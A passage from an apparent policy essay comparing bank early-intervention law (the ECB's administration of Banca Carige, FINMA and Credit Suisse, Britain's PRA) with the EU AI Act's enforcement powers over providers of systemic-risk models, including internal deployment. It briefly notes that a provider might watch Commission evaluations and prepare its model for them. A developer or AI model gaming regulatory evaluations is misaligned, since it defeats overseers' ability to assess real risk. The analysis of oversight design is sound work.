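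The EBA surveyed supervisors' experience in a 2020 discussion paper and identified the overlap between early-intervention powers and ordinary supervisory powers as a central difficulty. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, reviewed the ECB's crisis management in 2018 and found its guidance on early intervention underdeveloped, with no objective criteria for deciding that a bank had entered a crisis. The auditors could not judge how well the ECB used its powers in practice, because the ECB refused to hand over much of the evidence. An AI regulator's auditors would need a legal right to see such evidence, or nobody outside the regulator could detect forbearance.

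In 2023 the European Commission proposed new conditions for early intervention. Better Regulation's *Detailed Explanation of the Specific Provisions of the Proposal* reproduces the Commission's reasoning. The proposal would link early intervention to the conditions for ordinary supervisory measures and clarify when supervisors may dismiss managers or appoint administrators. A companion proposal would put the ECB's early-intervention powers in a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, whereas a directive generally takes effect through each country's own legislation.

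In June 2025 the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a crisis-management reform that started from these proposals, though its terms may differ. Clearer conditions would help a supervisor who wants to intervene, but would do little to make one act who prefers to wait.

### How the ECB took over Carige's board

The ECB had supervised Banca Carige directly since 2014. The appeal judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Grande Sezione)* (2025), puts the bank's losses between December 2014 and the start of 2019 at more than €1.6 billion. The bank did not meet its minimum capital requirements on 1 January 2018, so the condition in Article 27 was met at least a year before the ECB appointed administrators.

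The bank tried several times to fix the problem in 2018, and each attempt failed. The last was a plan to exchange subordinated bonds for new shares, which would have turned debt into capital and shrunk the existing shareholders' stakes. At an extraordinary general meeting on 22 December 2018, shareholders holding 70% of the capital opposed the plan, according to the judgment. The EU's lower court, the General Court, later described the vote as only a request to postpone. The largest shareholders were the Malacalza family, who owned 27.5% of the bank at the time, according to *EU court* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

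Seven directors then resigned, including the chair, the deputy chair and the general manager. Under the bank's statutes and Italian law, their resignations ended the whole board's mandate, and the four remaining directors stayed on only to handle day-to-day business. The bank also had too little capital and no agreed way to raise more.

On 1 January 2019, when the bank's shares were not trading, the ECB dissolved Banca Carige's board, appointed three temporary administrators in its place, and replaced the members of the supervisory committee. It told the new team to bring the bank back into lasting compliance with its capital requirements. The shareholders' meeting lost its functions, so shareholders could not elect a different board.

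The ECB extended the administration three times, until 31 January 2020. The administration lasted thirteen months, slightly longer than the directive normally allows. In August 2019 the administrators signed a binding agreement to recapitalise the bank, and on 20 September the shareholders approved it at a meeting the administrators had called. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Carige arrives ruling against BCE*, the rescue included €700 million from the Interbank Deposit Protection Fund, an Italian deposit-insurance scheme, and €200 million of convertible bonds. BPER, another Italian bank, later bought a majority of the shares.

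The intervention worked in the sense that Carige raised its capital without going into resolution. But it did not come early, and the deposit-insurance scheme had to supply much of the money. Intervening in 2018 would have given the bank an extra year to look for investors, though no one can say how much that would have saved.

Carige also shows that removing a bank's board does not solve the problem if the supervisor still needs the owners' money or votes. The ECB could replace the directors, but the administrators still went back to the shareholders for approval of the new capital. The shareholders had blocked one plan in December and accepted another nine months later, presumably because they had fewer alternatives by then.

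### Who may sue

Francesca Corneli owned 200,000 Carige shares, or 0.000361% of its capital. On 12 July 2019 she asked the General Court to annul the decision and its extension. She had not yet seen the full text, because the ECB had refused to release it. *L'accesso ai documenti* (Lo Conte, 2023) describes how shareholders had to sue separately for access, and won rulings against the ECB in June 2020 and June 2022.

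The ECB had addressed its decision to the bank. Under EU law, anyone else who wants to challenge such a decision must show that it concerns them "directly and individually". The ECB and the Commission argued that it did not concern Corneli in this way. A shareholder needed 1% of the ordinary shares to propose candidates for the board, 2.5% of the capital to bring a liability claim against directors and 5% to call a meeting. Her holding was far below all of these thresholds, and about 35,000 other shareholders were in the same position.

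The General Court accepted Corneli's case in October 2022, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed on this point in July 2025. She could not have used those rights alone, but before the administration she could have joined with other shareholders to use them. The ECB's decision removed that possibility, so it affected her directly. It also affected her individually because she belonged to a group, however large, whose members were identifiable when the ECB acted.

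The ruling gives even very small shareholders the right to challenge a major intervention in their bank. Without that right, there might be nobody with both the legal standing and the motive to sue, because a bank run by the ECB's appointees is unlikely to sue the ECB. Legislators who want administrators for AI developers would face the same problem, and they would have to decide whether small investors, employees with shares or only the former board should be able to go to court.

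### The wrong ground

On the merits, the case turned on a detail of Italian drafting. When an EU banking rule takes the form of a directive, the ECB applies the national law that implements it. Italy had implemented Articles 28 and 29 of the directive in separate articles of its banking code, with different lists of grounds:

| Ground | Removing directors and managers (Article 69-octiesdecies) | Dissolving the board and appointing administrators (Article 70) |
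|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches of law or statutes, or serious irregularities | Yes | Yes |
| Particularly significant deterioration of the bank | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Expected serious financial losses | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Reasoned request from the board or an extraordinary shareholders' meeting | Not mentioned | Yes |

The ECB justified the administration by the "significant deterioration" of Carige's situation, but it acted under Article 70, which does not include that ground. The General Court therefore annulled both the original decision and the first extension.

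The ECB and the Commission replied that the directive plainly allows a temporary administrator when a bank deteriorates, and that the Italian article should be read consistently with it. They also pointed out that the literal reading would, strangely, let the supervisor remove every director of a deteriorating bank but not appoint administrators to replace them.

The General Court answered that judges must interpret national law in conformity with a directive where they can, but may not contradict the national law's wording. The ECB also could not bypass the Italian text by applying the directive itself, because a directive is addressed to governments and cannot by itself impose obligations on private parties. The court did not go on to examine Corneli's other pleas.

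This strictness is good in principle, because removing the board that a company's owners chose is a severe step, and the owners should be able to find the grounds for it in the law. But a bank that had lost €1.6 billion in four years could surely expect further serious losses, which Article 70 mentions. Italy made essentially this argument when it supported the appeals.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended in November 2024 that the Court dismiss both appeals, according to the legal news service MLex (2024). The Court instead set aside the annulment on 15 July 2025 and held that the ECB had been entitled to rely on Article 70.

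The Court reasoned that "significant deterioration" and "expected serious losses" are both general terms and mean nearly the same thing. If a bank is deteriorating significantly, serious losses may follow, and if it expects serious losses, it is deteriorating. The Court also presumed that Italy had intended to implement the directive fully. The first argument is weak because a loss that may happen is not quite the same as a loss that the supervisor expects. The distinction hardly mattered for Carige, but it could matter a great deal for a bank with a governance scandal and no losses yet.

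The ECB won this point, but only after an annulment and nearly three years of appeals. It could probably have avoided the dispute by citing the expected losses in its original decision. An AI regulator would be more exposed to such a mistake, because courts have far less experience with terms such as "loss of control" than with bank losses. Its orders should therefore state their reasons in the same words as the statutory trigger and cite every ground they can rest on.

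The Court of Justice sent Corneli's other six pleas back to the General Court. They included her claims that the administration was disproportionate and that the ECB had appointed administrators who had held important positions in running the bank. The Court of Justice held that the directive's sequence of measures is proportionate in general, because a supervisor may appoint an administrator only after judging that new managers would not be enough. It did not decide whether the ECB had used the sequence properly at Carige.

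### Six years of review

The administration lasted thirteen months, but the General Court took more than three years to give its first ruling on Corneli's claim. By then the administration had been over for more than two and a half years. The appeal judgment came six years after she sued and did not end the case. Filing a claim does not automatically suspend the challenged decision, although EU courts can suspend it in urgent cases while they consider the claim.

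By the time of the appeal, Corneli no longer owned any Carige shares. She told the Court of Justice that the administrators' decisions had diluted her holding and eventually led to its compulsory sale in BPER's takeover. Because the bank could not be restored to its earlier state, the Court had to decide whether she could still benefit from the case. It held that she could, because an annulment could support a claim for damages.

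Damages claims against the ECB over its supervision of banks are very hard to win. The Malacalza family's investment company and Vittorio Malacalza sought about €880 million from the ECB over its supervision of Carige, including the administration. They had to prove that the ECB acted unlawfully and that this caused them actual damage. The unlawful conduct also had to be a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to confer rights on them. The General Court rejected the claim on 5 June 2024 (Chiaves and Sciortino, 2024, *Vigilanza BCE sulle banche europee*), without ruling on damage or causation.

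The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in May 2026, according to MLex's *Banca Carige shareholders lose European Central Bank damages appeal* (2026). The court corrected the lower court by holding that the ECB's supervisory rules can confer rights on shareholders, but found that the ECB had not breached them seriously enough to owe compensation. The Malacalza company's separate challenge to the administration was still before the General Court a month later, according to MLex's *Banca Carige's top shareholder disputes ECB intervention before EU judges* (2026). The company alleges that the decision was disproportionate and inadequately reasoned, and that there were conflicts of interest.

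Later court review let the ECB act on the day it thought necessary, and the courts have not held it liable for doing so. The owners got a slow review of the ECB's reasoning and had little prospect of a remedy. The delay would matter even more for an order against an AI model, which could be obsolete within a year or two. If a regulator wrongly blocked the model's release, a ruling six years later would be almost worthless to the developer. A law that relies on later review would therefore need to provide a fast hearing on whether to suspend the order, well before the full case is ready.

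## Credit Suisse and the powers Swiss supervisors lacked

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, nearly ran out of money in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to the other, UBS, within days. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had spent years inspecting, reprimanding and restricting the bank. FINMA concluded afterwards that it needed stronger powers. A parliamentary inquiry also recommended new powers, but found that FINMA had not fully used the ones it had.

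### From the highest alert to a forced sale

FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) traces Credit Suisse's problems back well before 2020, the year FINMA moved the bank to the strictest of its four levels of supervision. In March 2021 the bank closed four funds that it ran with the finance company Greensill and that held about $10 billion of its clients' money. The same month, it lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed.

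The bank lost CHF 1.7 billion in 2021 and CHF 7.3 billion in 2022. Its chair resigned in January 2022, and its chief executive was replaced in July. From April, FINMA pressed the bank to prepare ways of raising capital in an emergency, and in mid-July told it that these preparations were inadequate. On 1 October, a tweet about an unnamed bank in trouble set off rumours about Credit Suisse. Over the next three months, clients withdrew CHF 138 billion, more than a third of their deposits.

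FINMA and the Swiss National Bank then urged Credit Suisse to prepare a sale of the whole group. Credit Suisse needed a data room, where potential buyers could examine its confidential records, but set one up only after FINMA had intervened repeatedly.

2023 began more calmly, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank then unsettled markets everywhere. On 14 March Credit Suisse disclosed material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, and the next day its largest shareholder ruled out investing more. Clients withdrew CHF 2.7 billion on 14 March, CHF 13.2 billion on 15 March and CHF 17.1 billion on 16 March. Without further central bank loans, Credit Suisse would have been insolvent by midday on 17 March. UBS agreed to buy it on 19 March, and by the end of the month Credit Suisse had borrowed CHF 168 billion from the Swiss National Bank.

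The Credit Suisse group met its capital requirements throughout. Its common equity ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022, so a ladder of supervisory interventions based only on that ratio would not have triggered any action.

### Why hundreds of findings changed so little

FINMA had acted against Credit Suisse repeatedly. From 2012 it conducted 43 preliminary investigations of the bank, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal complaints. It completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, most of them in 2018 or later. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site inspections, which led to 382 demands for action. FINMA classed 113 of those demands as high-risk or critical.

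Credit Suisse usually responded to each finding by fixing the process that had gone wrong. It did not check whether other departments had the same weakness, so the next scandal came from a different business or country. An AI developer could make the same mistake by patching each dangerous behaviour its regulator found without changing the training or security practices that produced it.

The people responsible for misconduct also faced few consequences. Over ten years the bank made a cumulative loss of CHF 2.1 billion and awarded more than CHF 33 billion in variable pay. Senior staff could do well even after disciplinary cases, and shareholders approved the pay reports every year. The leadership also kept changing. By the last quarter of 2022, 11 of the 13 members of the executive board were new, and the people who had promised FINMA improvements had often left.

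Enforcement was also slow. FINMA imposed emergency restrictions within weeks of the Greensill and Archegos losses, but it did not conclude its formal proceedings until December 2022 and July 2023, and by the second date UBS already owned the bank.

### The powers FINMA asked for

FINMA wanted three main new powers, the first of which was the power to fine. It could order a bank that had broken the law to comply, and it could confiscate profits from serious violations, but it had no penalty it could increase when a bank kept breaking the rules.

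FINMA also wanted a senior managers regime, which gives each top manager a written list of responsibilities and holds them accountable for failures in those areas. Under existing law, FINMA had to prove that an individual had culpably caused a serious breach. If the person had failed to act, FINMA had to identify the exact duty they had neglected. This was very difficult at Credit Suisse, where committees shared many decisions. FINMA opened eight proceedings against the bank's managers. It dropped three after the managers promised never to hold a senior position in the regulated industry again, and the other five were still pending when it published its report.

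The third addition was more freedom to publish the results of enforcement cases. FINMA could do this only in exceptional circumstances, so customers and investors learned little about how often it had intervened. FINMA also suggested stronger powers over pay, and a law under which extra capital requirements would take effect immediately and courts would hear any appeal afterwards.

FINMA has a good case for individual responsibility rules, but a weaker one for the power to fine, because other authorities had already fined the same bank. By FINMA's figures, Credit Suisse had paid around CHF 15 billion in fines and settlements since 2010 without reforming. Shareholders bore most of that cost, while managers continued to receive bonuses. A Swiss fine would have had to be enormous to stand out, unless it was imposed on the managers.

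Publication would have helped most before 2021, when the bank still had time to respond to investor pressure. In the autumn of 2022, it might have started the feared bank run, and the authorities decided to say nothing publicly about the crisis. Even so, the finance minister and the central bank's chairman publicly supported the bank's new strategy that December. An early-intervention law should probably make publication routine while a firm is sound, and allow a delay when disclosure would do serious damage.

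### The powers it already had

Some lawyers and politicians were not convinced that the law was to blame. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF titled its commentary *FINMA’s admission of helplessness*. Thomas Hirschi, FINMA's head of bank supervision, insisted that FINMA had intervened "early and resolutely" (The Swiss Times, *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management*, 2023).

The most thorough assessment is the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). The committee blames the bank's leaders for the collapse and credits FINMA with ample use of inspections, stress tests and annual letters. But FINMA "very rarely" issued formal rulings, and it repeated some written requests for years. The committee wanted FINMA to put its demands in rulings, which are easier to enforce and can be challenged in court by the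 bank.

Swiss law also requires a bank and its leaders to guarantee proper business conduct as a condition of the bank's licence. In a statement accompanying the inquiry, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) regretted that FINMA never withdrew its recognition of that guarantee. Withdrawal was close to the strongest measure FINMA had, and using it against a few senior managers might have frightened the others. A threat to use it against the whole bank was less credible, because it would have endangered the licence of an institution that Switzerland could not risk closing.

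FINMA's own account makes it possible to compare what happened when it gave an order with what happened when it made a request.

| What FINMA wanted | How it intervened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cash reserves, 2020 | Higher binding requirement | The reserves covered the withdrawals of late 2022 |
| No new business that added risk in two divisions, and a cap on the investment bank's size, March–April 2021 | Immediate restrictions | The bank complied |
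| Better risk controls across the group | Enforcement rulings, inspections and letters | Some controls improved, but similar weaknesses appeared elsewhere |
| A Tier 1 capital ratio of 20% | A target, which the bank could miss for reasons outside its control | The bank was below it in 2022 |
| A workable emergency plan, 2022 | Repeated requests | FINMA found the bank's proposals inadequate |
| Lower bonuses, 2021 and 2022 | Pressure, with a weak legal basis | The bank cut its planned totals by CHF 0.5 billion and CHF 0.75 billion |

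The committee's criticism applies to the capital target and the emergency plan, where FINMA asked for something important and did not insist. But binding rulings did not fix the risk controls either. FINMA did best when it told the bank to stop doing something or to hold more of something, because both sides could easily check whether the bank had obeyed. An order to improve risk culture is much harder to enforce. A regulator of AI developers should likewise expect an order to suspend internal use of a model to be easier to enforce than an order to take safety more seriously.

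The record on pay supports FINMA more. FINMA's rules let a bank depart from its principles on bonuses if the bank explained why, and FINMA did not go to court because it expected to lose. The law did have a gap here, although a test case might have shown how large it was.

### A capital problem that FINMA helped to hide

One of FINMA's decisions is harder to attribute to a lack of powers. Credit Suisse's parent bank, the group's main operating company, owned the foreign subsidiaries and had less capital than the group as a whole. Part of its reported capital depended on how it valued those subsidiaries.

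Suppose a parent bank buys two subsidiaries for 50 each, and one is now worth 70 and the other 30. If it values them together, they are still worth 100 and it records no loss. If it values them one by one, its capital falls by 20, because it must write down the second but may not value the first above cost.

Swiss accounting law was about to require the second method. In 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse a "regulatory filter", which let it keep the benefit of the first method when calculating its capital ratio. FINMA expected the filter to add about CHF 8 billion to the parent bank's capital, but it added CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019.

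The parent bank reported a common equity ratio of 9.7% in the third quarter of 2022. The committee calculated that without the filter the ratio would have been about 5%, well below the minimum. It found the filter lawful but inappropriate, and concluded that it had let the bank avoid raising more capital at a time when doing so might have been easier. FINMA told the committee that Credit Suisse had agreed to stricter treatment of its subsidiaries only in exchange for the filter, but the committee found no evidence of this.

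The bank disclosed the filter every quarter, as FINMA required, but in a form that outsiders could hardly understand. When the inquiry reported, FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter. The episode resembles the thrift crisis, in which American regulators relaxed accounting rules and waited. An intervention ladder depends on the measurements that trigger it, and a supervisor that can adjust those measurements for a single firm can practise forbearance without refusing to act.

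### How Britain handles the same problems

The United Kingdom already has most of what FINMA asked for. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, uses a Proactive Intervention Framework with five stages. A bank in stage 1 has a low risk of failing, and a bank in stage 2 has a moderate risk. In stage 3 its survival is in doubt unless it acts, in stage 4 it is at imminent risk of failing, and in stage 5 it is in resolution or being wound up.

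Supervisors assign the stage by judging how close the bank is to failure, based on its business, management, capital and cash, and no ratio determines the result. As the stage rises, they collect more information and expect the bank to do more. By stage 3 they may press for new managers, limits on dividends or business, and use of the recovery plan. The PRA keeps each bank's stage confidential because publishing it could cause a run.

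Britain's framework could have flagged Credit Suisse while the bank's ratios were healthy, but FINMA's ratings did flag it in 2020. Neither system requires the supervisor to take a particular measure at a particular level. Britain's advantage lies more in the legal powers behind its framework.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the PRA can impose requirements on a bank on its own initiative, such as a ban on taking new business or moving assets. It can do this if the bank is failing, or likely to fail, the basic conditions of its authorisation, or if the requirement would advance the PRA's objectives. The second ground is very broad and doesn't require a breach. The requirement can take effect immediately if the PRA reasonably considers that necessary.

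The bank may take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court independent of the PRA. The tribunal can suspend the requirement while it hears the case. If it finds against the PRA on a supervisory measure of this kind, it generally sends the decision back for reconsideration instead of replacing it. Court review comes after the PRA's decision, but the bank has a clear route to an early hearing on suspension.

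Britain's senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016. The regulator must approve senior managers before they start, and each has a statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. That is easier than proving that the manager personally committed the breach, though cases remain rare and slow. In 2023 the PRA fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018.

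Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos partly tested the British system, because they ran through London companies that the PRA supervised. The PRA fined those companies £87 million in July 2023, the same month that FINMA closed its own Archegos case without a fine. But the British powers had not prevented the loss, and the fine came more than two years after it, when the cost fell on UBS. The comparison supports FINMA's claim that it lacked a way to punish the bank, but gives little reason to think that fines would have saved Credit Suisse.

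### The Swiss reform

A government-appointed expert group found weaknesses in Swiss supervision in 2023, as finews.asia reported in *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, proposed stronger powers in an April 2024 report on banking stability and gave more detail in June 2025. The plans include a senior managers regime, a power for FINMA to fine banks, and a firmer legal basis for early intervention.

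These proposals still need legislation. The government gave priority to a separate measure on bank capital, opening a consultation on it in September 2025, and did not expect changes to the Banking Act to take effect before 2028. FINMA could therefore still have much the same powers over managers five years after the collapse.

UBS has objected mainly to the capital measure, which would require the Swiss parent bank to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with its own capital, so that a fall in their value could not weaken the parent as it did at Credit Suisse. UBS estimated in June 2025 that it would need about $24 billion more capital, and called the increase extreme and out of line with international standards. It supported most of the other proposals in principle. The government can answer that UBS is now the only global bank in Switzerland, and the inquiry found that it is far larger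 relative to its home economy than comparable banks elsewhere.

The power to fine also raises a legal problem, because banks must give their supervisor complete information, while anyone facing punishment normally has a right not to incriminate themselves. If FINMA could use a bank's own reports to fine it, the bank might become less open, and Credit Suisse was already poor at keeping FINMA informed. Legislators could limit the use of compulsory disclosures as evidence, but this would make fines harder to impose. An AI law that relies on developers to report their own incidents would need a similar compromise.

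FINMA opposes having the power to approve or direct a bank's strategy, although it lists Credit Suisse's failure to carry out its strategies among the main causes of the collapse. It argues that this power would create moral hazard, presumably because owners and creditors would expect a rescue if an officially approved strategy failed. It prefers to let the board choose the strategy and to demand more capital for riskier choices.

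## The EU AI Act's powers over providers of the largest models

Among the AI laws and proposals discussed here, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to an intervention ladder already in force. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information from a developer, test its model and request the model's removal from the EU market. It cannot replace the developer's managers, and it is unclear how far it can act while a model is still inside the company that trained it.

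### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The Act calls developers "providers". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale, according to Springlex's annotated copy of part of the Act, *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control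 and cyberattacks.

Nobody can measure all that directly, so Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of that number multiplies the model's weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. A model with 70 billion weights and the same data would need 6.3 × 10^24 and fall below it.

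A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Once a model has this status, its provider must test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties. The computing threshold determines which providers have the duties, but crossing it doesn't oblige the Commission to intervene, whereas an American bank supervisor must intervene when a bank's capital falls too low.

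### From an alert to a recall

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out these powers in *Article 90* (alerts), *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluations), *Article 93* (measures) and *Article 101* (fines). The Commission's AI Office carries out most of the work.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | The provider's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The scientific panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | A majority of the panel | It has no formal role |
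| Structured dialogue | None; it may come before any of the next four steps | AI Office | It can explain its safeguards and offer commitments |
| Information request | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | Commission | It must learn the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | AI Office, after consulting national governments' representatives on the AI Board | It must learn the reasons, and can object to the outside experts |
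| Mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Commission | It normally has a hearing first |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | It normally has a hearing first |

The scientific panel has up to 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of its members for an alert, or 31 votes when the panel is full. A third of the members can back a request for information from a provider, though the AI Office can turn it down. The Commission can use its powers without an alert, and it doesn't have to use them after one. The Basel Committee recommends that bank supervisors record their reasons for not acting, as a safeguard against forbearance, but Article 90 doesn't require the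 Commission to do so.

The structured dialogue is optional and has no time limit. A provider could use it to fix a problem quickly, or to stall. If the AI Office continues the dialogue when it should make a formal request, it could end up in the same position as FINMA did over Credit Suisse's emergency plan.

When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can examine much more than the product that customers use. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and might prepare its model for them.

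Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to have more evidence to request an extra safeguard than to request a recall. Its first branch lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can request safety mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The last branch, which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, does not mention an evaluation. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would probably stop the Commission from requesting a recall when a milder measure would be enough.

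In practice, a provider can cut off customers in minutes if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

Article 94 gives the provider a right to a hearing by applying the safeguards of EU product-safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

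The procedural rules also let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to the provider having infringed the Act.

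The power to order interim measures is the closest thing in the EU system to an emergency power, but a provider could argue that the Commission has no legal right to it. The Act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the rules only settle how to do so quickly. Both arguments are reasonable. Given the ECB's long dispute over its legal basis for acting at Carige, it would be safer to put the power in the Act itself.

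### Binding commitments

A provider can also offer during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, for example by delaying a feature until outside testers have examined it. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Such a deal is quicker than a contested measure, and the provider has little basis for complaining that its own proposal is unworkable. The danger is that the Commission accepts too little. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise or gave misleading information, or if the risk from the model changes significantly.

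### Fines and the Court of Justice

Article 93 allows the Commission to make "requests" of providers, but the Commission cannot switch off a model itself. It can fine a provider that refuses a request, withholds information, blocks an evaluation or otherwise infringes the Act, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

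The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. If a developer has a turnover of €1 billion but belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine is €9 billion on Freshfields' reading and €30 million otherwise. Using the previous year's turnover favours a company that is growing fast. A provider whose turnover has just risen from €5 billion to €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €150 million.

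Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the confidential parts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Its power over the Commission's other decisions is narrower. If a provider contested a recall, the EU courts could annul it but could not replace it with a different measure. As with Carige, the court review would come after the decision.

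A rich developer might decide to pay the fine and keep its model on sale. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day that a company disobeys, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines. The Commission could presumably fine a provider again for continuing to refuse, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

### No power over managers or owners

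The larger gap is that every measure is either a requirement concerning the model or a fine on the company. Even if the Commission concludes that a developer's leaders are reckless, it cannot vet or dismiss them or appoint an administrator, as EU bank supervisors can. It also cannot suspend an owner's voting rights, stop dividends or force the company to raise money for better security.

Removing a model from the market may well be enough when the model is the problem, but it is a poor remedy for a company that repeatedly ignores its own safety staff, because the same people will train the next model. Fines may not help either, as Credit Suisse showed.

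The decision-maker is also different. The EU treaties protect the ECB's independence, whereas politicians lead the Commission and also negotiate trade with the United States, where many of the largest developers are based. Help Net Security expects enforcement to add to existing tensions between the Commission and American AI companies. A commissioner could have reasons to delay a recall that are unrelated to the model.

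### Training and internal use

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of public ones. Whether the Act applies during this internal use is disputed.

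The argument against starts with the Act's scope. The Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, or who puts a system into service in the EU. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use, but the Act does not use that phrase for models on their own. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is on the market or in service.

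Pistillo's best argument on the other side relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers usually connect a model to the company's code and give it permission to run programs, which makes it part of a system. If staff in a developer's Dublin office use the resulting coding agent, the model inside it would therefore be "on the market" even though no customer has seen it.

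The Commission's guidelines support this view, since they give use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. The opposite reading would also be perverse, because the Act could then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most powerful models.

However, the developer has a good answer in the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would qualify, but one that writes much of the code for its next product probably would not. A court would have to decide how much help counts as "essential". Moreover, a recital can clarify an article but cannot override it.

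Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and research that serves a product. On his reading, a model that scientists train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but one that helps train a commercial successor would not. He admits that the line is blurry, since a scientific discovery may end up in a product.

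On the whole, Pistillo has the better argument about internal use within the EU, though he calls the question open. His argument is weaker if only staff in California use the model. It might still apply if the company shares the output with colleagues in Europe, but some developers could easily avoid sharing it.

The Commission's legal case for intervening is even weaker during training, because Article 2(8) exempts at least some activity before a model goes into service anywhere. Yet providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the duty to reduce systemic risk appears to cover a model's development as well as its sale. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read them as letting the Commission examine how a provider trained a model that it has released. The Commission would find it much harder to defend an order to stop training a model that isn't yet on the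 market.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not state this, and whether it is correct depends on how the courts rule on scope.

Even with a ruling in the Commission's favour, restriction, withdrawal and recall would affect only a model's availability on the market. A developer could comply with a withdrawal by cutting off its customers and keep using the model internally. To limit internal use, the Commission would have to use mitigation measures, which would require an evaluation first.

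### What the code of practice adds

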